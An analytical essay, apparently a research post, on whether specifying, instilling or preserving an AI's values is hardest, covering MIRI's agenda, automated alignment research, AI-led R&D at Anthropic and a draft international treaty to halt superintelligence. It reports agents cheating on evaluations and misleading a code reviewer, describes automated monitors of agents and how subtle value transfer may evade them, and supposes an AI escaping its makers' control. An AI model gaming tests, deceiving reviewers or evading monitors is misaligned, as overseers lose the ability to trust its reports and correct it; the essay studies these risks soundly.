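The futility argument applies equally to specification. If nothing can preserve an AI's values, there is no point in specifying them, since the right values will soon turn into something else. The formula is symmetrical, so with *K* at 0.01, raising *S* from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.004 to the result.

Tomasik gives the fullest case for the mirror argument's main premise, though he thinks it very unclear whether future civilisations will preserve their goals. He compares us to a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and expects the trend to continue forever. People who expect moral concern to keep widening because it has done so for a few centuries may be making the same mistake. He thinks it would be surprising if, of all the life forms that have existed, people of this century were the ones whose values lasted billions of years.

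Tomasik also doubts that advanced AI will make values more stable. Its goals may come from many interacting parts, as in an economy, with no single utility function to protect. Developers can edit software much faster than evolution changes brains, so values might drift faster. Competition could also push AIs to improve themselves before they know how to do so reliably. Tomasik quotes Hanson, who thinks an AI's values could be stored separately and protected against internal changes, but expects values to drift anyway as competition and outside influence change which AIs have power.

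Tomasik notes, however, that stability tends to last once a civilisation reaches it. He compares a civilisation to a golf ball that rolls around until it falls into a hole. To see how this affects the mirror argument, suppose that in each century today's values have a 10% chance of becoming permanent and a 50% chance of drifting away, and that if neither happens, the next century has the same odds. Their overall chance of becoming permanent is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. That is low but well above zero, and the values people start with make a large difference. Forethought similarly answers the worry that present actions will have no lasting effect by arguing that values, institutions and the distribution of resources might be locked in during this century.

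Specifying good values may have lasting effects even without lock-in. Tomasik discusses an argument by Christiano that AI could let owners of capital keep their share of influence, since machines might adopt their owners' values more fully than children or employees do. Christiano concedes that only the average share would stay constant, because some investments succeed and others fail. But a constant average is enough for specification to have a lasting expected effect. If good values start with 11% of the influence instead of 10%, and each share is as likely to grow as to shrink by a given percentage, their expected share later is still one percentage point higher. Tomasik replies that the changes won't be so balanced, since wars destroy more wealth in some countries than in others, and coalitions form against whoever is strongest. This weakens the argument, but people might be able to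 foresee these changes, unlike random ones.

Anyone who accepted both futility arguments would stop work on both tasks, even when success at both is possible. If *S* and *K* both start at zero, improving either one alone achieves nothing, but raising both to 0.5 gives a 25% chance of success. Each argument rests on the assumption that failure at the other task is fixed. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay contains a version of both arguments, since he also writes that a designer's intentions make no difference without a technical solution. He concluded that people need to succeed at every stage.

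### Whether a method for successors would work for the first AI

Work on preservation might also help people give the first AI their values. Stuart Armstrong argued that developers must aim for human values from the start. In reply, one commenter described a possible case for first solving the more general problem of how a designer can make a more powerful successor share its values. AIs will probably design such successors, so they will need a method for this. If the method is general enough, people could use it to build the first AI, treating themselves as the designers and the AI as their successor.

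If this is right, *S* and *K* aren't separate tasks, and the formula understates the value of preservation research. Suppose such a method raised *K* from 0.5 to 0.9 and also raised *S* from 0.01 to 0.03. Leaving correction aside, success would rise from 0.005 to 0.027. Better preservation alone would raise it to 0.009, so the combined gain is more than five times as large.

The commenter raised two doubts about the argument. An AI might be able to read its own values directly, which people can't do, and it might also be better equipped than people to solve the problem of its own successors. Armstrong answered that the successor problem matters but "assumes we have the values already". A method for copying values from one AI to the next can't be used until there are values to copy, and people have no file that contains humane values.

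Armstrong's answer seems right about any method that starts from a finished set of values. Such a method could still help people instil the values they had specified, by showing them how to build a system that reliably acts on a given target. A preservation method could help with specification only if it referred to the designer's values without first reading them, for instance by telling the successor to find out what its designer would want on reflection. That would be a form of indirect specification, and someone would still have to define the procedure.

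Armstrong considered a somewhat different problem, in which an AI designs successors while knowing that its own values are imperfect. A solution would have to pass on the AI's doubts about its values along with the values, so that each successor kept looking for mistakes instead of protecting them.

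## How the answer changes what researchers should work on

To decide where to work, researchers need to know how much difference their work would make, not just which task is harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specification has a 20% chance of success and preservation a 60% chance, and that a good outcome needs both. The overall chance is 12%. Ten more researchers could raise the chance for specification to 21%, which would bring the overall chance to 12.6%, or raise the chance for preservation to 75%, which would bring it to 15%. Although specification is much harder in this example, working on preservation would improve the overall chance five times as much.

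Extra work on a problem makes little difference when nobody can think of a useful next step, and less difference when the problem is crowded, because other people have probably made the easiest progress already. AI companies have a commercial reason to work on instilling values, since customers want models that do as they ask. They probably earn much less by finding out whether a model's tenth successor will share its values. Some problems also need solving sooner than others. People can put off much of the work of specifying values if they will still be able to correct an AI later, but they need some way to check an AI's successors before they let it build them unsupervised.

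Safety research can also have downsides. In 2013, a critic told Muehlhauser that MIRI's work would draw talented people into problems whose solutions also make AI more capable, leaving less time for everything else. Muehlhauser asked whether the critic would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort behind it to one with 40. The critic wasn't sure, because an AI with almost the right values might be worse than one indifferent to people. The worry about capabilities applies more to some tasks than others. A better way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful, while progress in population ethics probably doesn't.

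### Problems an AI could solve later

In 2011, Muehlhauser asked which problems people would have to solve themselves and which a successful Friendly AI could solve. If an AI can safely solve a problem later, working on it now may be a poor use of researchers' time, however hard the problem is.

People can safely delegate research to an AI only if it is trying to help or they can tell good answers from bad ones. Under supervision, AIs could do much of the research on keeping values right, because people can test whether a retrained model lies more often than before. Research on getting values right may be harder to delegate, even though people need the most help with it, because no test shows whether an answer is right on questions such as those in population ethics.

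The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that people may need to secure only the first system. Like Salib, he expects an AI to hesitate before improving itself, in case the improved version wants something else. His example is an AI in 2052 that wants paperclips and has escaped its makers' control. It faces the same problem its makers did, with the added evidence that their attempt to solve it failed.

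Millidge thinks the same reasoning would protect people if the first AI were friendly:

1. People build an AI of roughly human ability with good values.
2. It refuses to create a more capable version until it knows how to give that version the same values.
3. The new version therefore has good values too, and is just as careful about the next one.

People would then have to solve the problem only for AI at about their own level. This resembles Christiano's view that a well-calibrated agent will be careful enough about its successors. Millidge says this could be a large simplification, but adds that someone needs to check every step and that nobody knows how hard the later steps are.

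Suppose the first AI cares slightly too little about people being able to change their minds. At human-level ability, this hardly matters, because people can ignore an assistant that is sometimes pushy. The AI builds a successor and carefully confirms that it has the same values. Several versions later, an AI with the same small fault is reorganising whole economies, and it chooses arrangements that people like now but can never undo. Millidge's argument depends on values staying good at every level of power, and we can't establish that by observing an AI at human level.

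Some faults in an AI would be less serious than others. If the AI is wrong about a fact it wants to get right, such as whether fish feel pain, a more capable successor may correct the mistake. But if it doesn't care about fish, better knowledge won't help. A fault in its caution would be worse still, since it might build a successor before it was able to check one.

The argument works best for an AI that accepts correction and, as Armstrong suggested, passes on its doubts about its own values. People would not have to instil a full set of humane values, but they would have to instil these traits before they started delegating. The AI would also need the power to refuse, which it lacks while developers decide when to train the next model.

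### How MIRI divided its effort

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's technical research agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They wanted agents that reliably pursue the goals they are given, agents that help their programmers correct mistakes, and a way to specify good goals. They looked for problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI.

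Four of their six topics concerned reliable agents: how an agent should model a world that it is part of, how it should make decisions, how it should reason about logical facts it hasn't had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The last is about preservation, while the others are mostly groundwork for building an agent that pursues any chosen goal. Correctable agents and value specification had one topic each.

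Soares and Fallenstein gave reliable agents the most space because that challenge offered the most questions people could work on at the time. They thought specification was vital, but described some of its problems as "largely still in the realm of philosophy". They also included some technical questions about it. For example, training examples that label happy people as good may not show whether human-shaped robots count as people, or whether a breeze matters. An AI should notice these gaps and ask about the ones people are likely to care about.

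One test for delegating research to an AI is whether its own interests would conflict with the task. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if it saw poorly at first, because seeing better helps with almost any goal. But an AI with a reason to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design an AI that has no such reason.

They also wanted theory to come before testing. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program that had to produce an oscillator used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that solution, and a superintelligent system might find far stranger ones.

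Some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded more like general AI research than alignment. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that progress on them might help people build any intelligent system, but expected it to help much more with building aligned ones. A bigger difficulty is that theory helps only if somebody builds an AI that uses it. In a conversation MIRI (2014) published, Muehlhauser said the fastest route to general AI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other methods. Yudkowsky had little hope that such a project could add MIRI's results at the end, so he was counting on developers who designed for safety from the beginning.

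The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt replied that the more people work on technical safety, the later developers can add safety to a system. Today's AI companies rely on something like this view, since they shape a model's values mostly after pre-training. Nobody knows whether that will work for a superintelligence, but there are now few places to apply research that requires a completely different design.

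In 2024, MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority, though it continued some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier development for a very long time. It changed priorities because it thought time was too short, not because it had a new view about which task is harder. Someone who expected to have fifty more years could accept MIRI's pessimism about the present pace and still want to continue its 2014 agenda.

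### What AI developers are working on

Published work shows which problems an organisation studies but not how much it spends on each. Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec are both work on specification. They state how a model should behave now and defer most of the question of what people would want on reflection.

Much of the companies' other alignment research is about instilling values. OpenAI, for example, used reinforcement learning to train a model in beneficial traits, and Anthropic is testing whether AI agents can develop such training methods themselves. OpenAI also tested how well the model withstood later harmful training, which bears on preserving values, as do Google DeepMind's two studies of Gemini.

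Some plans now include delegating alignment research to AI. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that can advance both deep learning and alignment, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), however, Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues argue that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people's flawed judgement lets its errors through. Several of them have worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

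Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. Within the AI-driven part of that work, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these figures conservative and points out, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research depends more on people than on computers. The figures don't separate work on specification, instilling and preservation, so they can't show whether the company is neglecting one of them.

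### Models that help build their successors

In the conversation MIRI published, Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with learned components that recognise images. He was much more nervous about a learned system that decides how to modify itself, because "each self modification is a potentially critical failure". AI companies now use learned systems for much of the work of building new models.

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that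 more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5.

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, including Slack messages. The company acknowledges that these measurements have no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. An average can also hide whether Claude leads the work that shapes the next model's values, which matters most for preserving them. Claude might lead a quarter of the work without influencing those values, or lead a much smaller share that includes choosing the training data.

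Outside evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up the work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it was very uncertain about that figure, and found that people still mostly used AI as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check much of this.

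On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

If capabilities improve twice as fast, researchers who expected four years before AI reached a certain level have only two. Automation might speed up safety research equally, which would leave the balance between safety and capabilities unchanged. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help show whether it does. Work that depends on human judgement may be the first to fall behind. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90%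 of its code*.

Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. A monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked over 21,000. A separate system reviewed what the agents had done and referred about 50 cases a week to people. Such monitoring can stop plainly harmful actions, but it seems less likely to catch a choice of training data that slightly changes the next model's values, since one model can pass on a preference, such as a fondness for wolves, to another even through lists of numbers.

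Anthropic has also begun to limit when a new model may help build the next one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, describes the rule, which chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30. The delay gives people some time to test the model before its faults can spread to later models.

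However, the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety. Alignment work shapes a successor's values most directly, so a faulty model could still affect them during the 14 days. Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety. A rule that better preserved values would keep an untested model out of its successor's alignment training.

### AI agents as alignment researchers

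*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests how much alignment research AI can already do. It covers ten failures: flattery, deception, made-up claims, hidden uncertainty, power seeking, reward hacking, social bias, privacy violations, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and obedience to instructions hidden in data.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program tested the model. The agents could read and build on one another's results.

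Each test measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

improvement = (score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a perfect score of 1 counts as 50%, because it closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of three to five such figures, so they couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test. If a method achieved 100% on one test and nothing on another, the ordinary average would be 50%, but the geometric mean would be zero.

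The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they almost always reduced the failure in Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour in staged conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the people had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. The comparison is therefore better evidence about cost than about talent. Five agents working for 48 hours at about $4 an hour each cost about $960, not counting the training hardware,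 while eight hours of one person's time cost $1,200.

In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data to help align a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some of its alignment training but not most of it. With only about 2,400 examples, the resulting model scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for Millidge's idea that each AI could help make the next one safe. But Sonnet was trying to raise the model's score on the same kind of audit used to grade it, so the 65% may overstate how well the training worked.

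Sonnet had to address all ten failures together because fixing one can make another worse. For example, training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce its bad tendencies.

Chen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but Opus 4.8 was both the researcher and the reviewer, so the two may share blind spots. A model that tried harder to hide its cheating might have succeeded.

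The study is good evidence that AI can do part of the work of instilling values when people already know what the failure is and how to measure it. It leaves open whether AI could find a failure nobody has thought of. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so we can learn little about preservation from the results. If agents can make this kind of repair easily, human researchers should probably spend more time deciding what to measure, looking for unknown failures and testing whether repairs last.

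Researchers could already test some of the views about which task is harder. For example, they could give a model a small known fault, have it help train a more capable successor, and see whether either model detects the fault.

| View | Research it favours | Finding that should change the holder's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Specification is hardest | Ways to find out what people would want on reflection, and searches for disastrous flaws in proposed targets | AIs remain correctable through many generations, so people can safely settle the final values later |
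| Instilling is hardest | Better training methods, and tests where acting on the stated values is costly and nobody seems to be checking | Models keep to their stated values on long, unsupervised tasks unlike any in their training |
| Preservation is hardest | Comparisons between each model and earlier ones, and training whose effects last | Values stay the same through a long series of successors that AIs helped to build, with little repair by people |
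| Only the first AI has to be right | Good values and caution in AI of about human ability | A model passes a small fault to a more capable successor, and neither detects it |
| People can't finish these tasks in time | Policy and agreements to slow development | Automation speeds up safety research, including the parts that are hard to measure, at least as much as it speeds up capabilities |

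## Global regulation as an alternative to solving either task

People who doubt that researchers can get an AI's values right, or keep them right, may want governments to act. Hibbard (2003) called for this long before MIRI (then the Singularity Institute, or SIAI) did, but for a different reason. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, he argued that the owners of powerful AI would choose its values. A company would choose profit, and a government would choose political or military power. Well-meaning researchers couldn't prevent this, because wealthy organisations would hire them, buy their ideas or seize them. He thought only a strong public movement, acting through elected governments, could make the owners protect everyone's interests.

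Yudkowsky replied the next day in an email, *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003). He wrote that few people want to destroy the world, and that the danger is someone doing it by accident. He argued that fighting over an AI's values was pointless, because an AI built without deep understanding wouldn't do what any side had asked. Anyone who did know how to give an AI chosen values, he thought, would also know how to give it values that represented everyone fairly.

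Yudkowsky thought Hibbard was assuming that it is easy to give an AI any values you like, and that a government inspector can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. He rejected both assumptions, and said he couldn't write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers already understood enough to write the same guidelines themselves.

Hibbard seems to have been right about who chooses an AI's values. Anthropic and OpenAI write the documents that describe their models' values, and they can instil some of those values without the deep understanding Yudkowsky had in mind. Knowing how to represent everyone fairly also doesn't give a company a reason to do it. But models still sometimes break limits that their developers set, and a law about whose values to use wouldn't prevent that.

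### One enforceable rule

Later that month, Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to "name one specific regulation, in enough detail to make it enforceable", that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. He said that no one who wanted to regulate AI had yet met the challenge.

Hibbard (2003) sent a draft by email three days later. It covered any machine that could perform at least *N* mathematical operations per second and that learned, meaning its responses changed over time. Such a machine would learn from human happiness, as in his 2001 book, and at first nothing else could reinforce its behaviour. Experts in human behaviour would train the program that recognised happiness. Hibbard guessed that *N* should be about 10^15, which he thought was low enough to cover any machine significantly more intelligent than a person. People could apply to exempt harmless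 programs that needed more speed.

He described a strict and a less strict way to enforce this. In the strict version, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. In the other, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors in their design teams and convinced the inspectors that the designs complied.

The police would search for illegal projects by looking for computers and experts. Chips are widespread but made in relatively few factories, so governments could require powerful chips to be built to stop working when someone connected too many of them without an inspection certificate. An ambitious project also needs many people, who may take bribes or fall out and inform on one another. Treaties would set up international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear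 material to weapons.

This is specific enough to answer at least half of Yudkowsky's challenge. But the rule may not have improved the chances of a safe outcome, because it would have made every powerful AI pursue recognisable signs of happiness, the goal that Yudkowsky expected to end in microscopic smiley-faces. If one company chooses a bad target, other companies' AIs may still be safe, but a bad target written into law would affect every company's AIs.

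Hibbard's draft also did little about preservation. He had written a few days earlier that once people had safe AIs, they could trust those AIs to design more intelligent ones and to check one another's designs. Enforcement would be necessary only until then.

### Why Yudkowsky came to support a halt

Hibbard considered prohibiting AI, leaving it alone and regulating it. He thought prohibition was politically unlikely because AI would create wealth and relieve people of work. He also thought it was technically impossible because people would build illegal AIs unless technological progress stopped worldwide. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) added that regulated superintelligent machines would be good at detecting illegal ones, so it was safer to build them under supervision than to wait for an outlaw to build one unexpectedly. This approach works only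 if the regulated machines are themselves safe.

Yudkowsky now supports the policy that Hibbard thought impossible. He and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In *Aligned to whom?*, a page on the book's companion site, they call for a halt to the development of superintelligence. They argue that whose values people would choose doesn't matter while nobody can get any particular goals into an AI. In their view, countries that disagree about religion and politics can still agree to a ban, because hardly anyone wants all life on Earth to end. They also warn that treating superintelligence as a prize encourages a race to build it.

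Yudkowsky held much the same view of the danger in 2003 and has mainly changed his mind about policy. One reason is that MIRI lost confidence that researchers would solve alignment before companies built superintelligence. A halt also avoids his old objection to regulation, because inspectors would only have to find out whether someone is training a very large AI, not judge whether its design is safe. He had also warned in 2003 that enormous computers might let people build AI by brute force without understanding it. That is fairly close to how companies later made language models, and it makes computing power an obvious thing to limit.

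### Replacing a solution, buying time or choosing the values

A permanent ban on dangerous AI could replace a technical solution, while a pause could allow more time to find one. Regulation could also decide whose values an AI gets. Which of these makes sense depends on why someone thinks the technical tasks are hard.

| Belief | What regulation would have to do |
|---|---|
| Nobody can ever specify humane values | Permanently ban AI too powerful for people to correct |
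| People can specify them, but not soon | Pause until they have |
| Present methods can't instil chosen values | Pause until better methods exist; choosing whose values to use achieves little before then |
| No AI can preserve its values through self-modification | Permanently ban AI that redesigns itself or builds successors unsupervised |
| Developers can do all of these tasks | Decide whose values they use |

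Hibbard's proposal fits the last row, and Yudkowsky's fits the third. Someone who accepts the futility argument has a reason to want a permanent ban, but that reason is weaker if people could safely correct an AI with imperfect values.

A permanent ban needs much more reliable enforcement than a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a 10% chance of making superintelligence safe if they build it now, and a 50% chance after a pause for twenty more years of research. The pause has a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and an early collapse returns the chance of success to 10%. The pause then has about a 67% chance of lasting the full twenty years (0.98^20). This makes the overall chance of success about 37%, so the pause is well worth having even though it fails a third of the time.

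A ban with the same yearly risk of collapse would have only a 13% chance of lasting a century. For a 90% chance, that risk would have to be about 0.1% a year. So someone who thinks specification is impossible has to hope for a far stronger agreement than someone who thinks it is slow.

### What MIRI's draft agreement would limit

In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a detailed plan for a pause that might last decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) starts from the claim that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely lead to catastrophe. The full paper needs a weaker premise, since it argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the agreement.

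The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, they might gain a couple of years.

The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can predict that reliably before training it.

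| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer submits its code and data, uses only approved methods, and waits for American and Chinese inspectors to agree |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| Above 10^23, for further training of models that predate the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start below the size of some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. People could keep using such models but couldn't retrain them heavily. The coalition could make exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, self-driving cars and safety testing.

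Scher and colleagues would also ban some research, including work on much better ways to train general-purpose AI and on more efficient AI chips. Otherwise AI could keep improving within the limits on training. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

The companion site for Yudkowsky and Soares's book also has a version of the treaty, in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. They present it as an illustration and say they aren't well versed in international law. Scher and colleagues likewise describe their numbers as best guesses.

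### How inspectors would check

Within 120 days, each country would have to find every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s and place it under monitoring at a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were.

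The limit of 16 is based on how long an illegal training run would take. Sixteen H100s running low-precision arithmetic at half their capacity perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site.

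They would then have to check what people did with the chips. Chips need to exchange much more data to train an AI than to run a finished one, so slow connections between them could permit ordinary use while making large-scale training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use, install cameras, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the owner had described it honestly. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off. Chips that could securely report their own use would make these checks less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues think such chips might take another two to five years to develop.

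Banned research is harder to detect than a data centre, so inspectors would watch people as well. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical to the most advanced work. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

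Much of this resembles the enforcement plan that Hibbard sent to Yudkowsky in 2003, including the chip factories, the informers and the comparison with the IAEA. But Hibbard wanted to make powerful AI pursue a particular goal, while MIRI's team wants nobody to build it yet.

### Breaches, withdrawal and the end of the halt

A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it to explain. The other country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer wasn't good enough, the coalition's executive council could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could impose more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

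As a last resort, members could take "protective actions", which include sabotaging an AI project with cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They could act against any country trying to build superintelligence, even one that had never signed. The attacking country would have to state its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and it couldn't use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

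The weakest part of this procedure is the council. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and both would have to approve any inspection or other action, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft would still let each country act on what its own intelligence services found. But bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a war between nuclear powers, so the threat of bombing would work better against small countries than against the two with the most advanced AI.

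A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. Even after it left, other members could attack it if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such rules may not hold. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues leave open the exact conditions for lifting the restrictions, but they suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a track record of solving problems over several years and there is an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Lifting the restrictions would also require strong controls on misuse and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

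Those conditions might be hard to meet during a halt. Researchers would have to test methods for superintelligence on much weaker AI, and a method that works at one level of ability may fail at another. The ban might also cover some alignment research, since better ways to make models do what people intend can make them more capable. A pause would give researchers more years, but they might make less progress each year on instilling and preserving values. Specification would suffer least, because much of the work on what people would want on reflection doesn't need a more powerful model.

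### Secret projects and cheaper training

Hibbard thought a secret project would be at a disadvantage because it would have to hide its computers and experts. Scher and colleagues agree about large projects. They think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find, and that intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

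This leaves a substantial gap. At the speed assumed for the limit of 16, a hidden group of 1,000 H100s would pass the banned level of 10^24 operations in about 12 days and reach 10^25 in about four months. Scher and colleagues can reply that they set the ban well below the level they consider dangerous, so a secret project would have to exceed it by a wide margin, and somebody involved might report it. That reply seems good at first, but it becomes weaker if dangerous AI can be trained with less computation.

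Hibbard's limit shows how quickly a threshold can become outdated. In 2003 he expected AI to appear first in facilities like one that performed 4 × 10^13 operations per second, and his limit of 10^15 was 25 times that speed. A single H100 chip now performs about 10^15 operations per second. MIRI's ban limits the total operations in a training run instead, so developers could train more capable AI within the limit by improving their training methods, but not just by using faster chips.

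Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23 after five years, which is below the ban's threshold. A single invention can also reduce the requirement suddenly. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, may have reduced it about sevenfold.

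They therefore see no way to avoid restricting research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. A ban would probably slow progress, because most researchers want to obey the law and need colleagues, funding and somewhere to publish. But it couldn't stop people from having ideas, and an entirely different approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers.

Existing models may be a more immediate problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running them didn't obviously do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. A year later, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own measure. If existing models can do much of the research, inspectors would also have to check what people ask them to do. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be more invasive and might become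 impossible, which is one of their reasons for not waiting.

### Power and lost benefits

An authority that can inspect data centres, read training data and monitor researchers could misuse its power. Scher and colleagues accept this but think the alternative is worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. To guard against misuse by the authority, they suggest limiting the purposes for which officials can use their powers and making their work more transparent.

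The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. But people who think nobody can instil chosen values shouldn't expect those ten people to control it. For them, the case for a halt has to rest on the danger of the AI itself, and the power a halt gives to governments is simply a drawback.

The draft also gives most countries little say. They could recommend amendments, but the council could ignore these and change the agreement for everyone. Hibbard wanted democratic governments under public pressure to control AI, and in 2003 he hoped that countries would become more democratic and cooperative before it arrived. MIRI's team bases its proposal on who has the chips and the researchers, which makes an agreement more practical but would give the Chinese government half the votes. Sharing power this way is less dangerous than sharing control of a superintelligence,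 because the council could forbid things but wouldn't have a superintelligent AI to enforce its own values.

A halt would also deprive people of the benefits of better AI, perhaps including treatments for diseases that will kill some of them in the meantime. Existing models and narrow medical tools would remain available but may not fully replace it. Other drawbacks, according to Scher and colleagues, are the loss of America's technological lead, the risk that inspections expose secrets, and damage to industry and financial markets.

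Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has a strong reason to accept a long delay, but someone who puts it at one in a thousand and expects AI to cure common diseases within a decade could reasonably reject one.

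### Keeping the rules from changing

A halt would have to survive changes of government and decades of commercial pressure. Regulators would face versions of the same tasks as AI developers. They would have to state the right rule, get people to follow it, and keep it right as circumstances change.

The draft would let the head of the coalition's technical body tighten or loosen some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. This protects the rules from hasty weakening, but it also lets either country block permanently stricter limits. A fixed limit becomes looser in effect as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency rose just 10% a year despite the research ban, then after twenty years a training run at the limit would achieve what takes nearly seven times as much computing now. The members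 would review the agreement every three years, but a review couldn't force either country to agree to changes.

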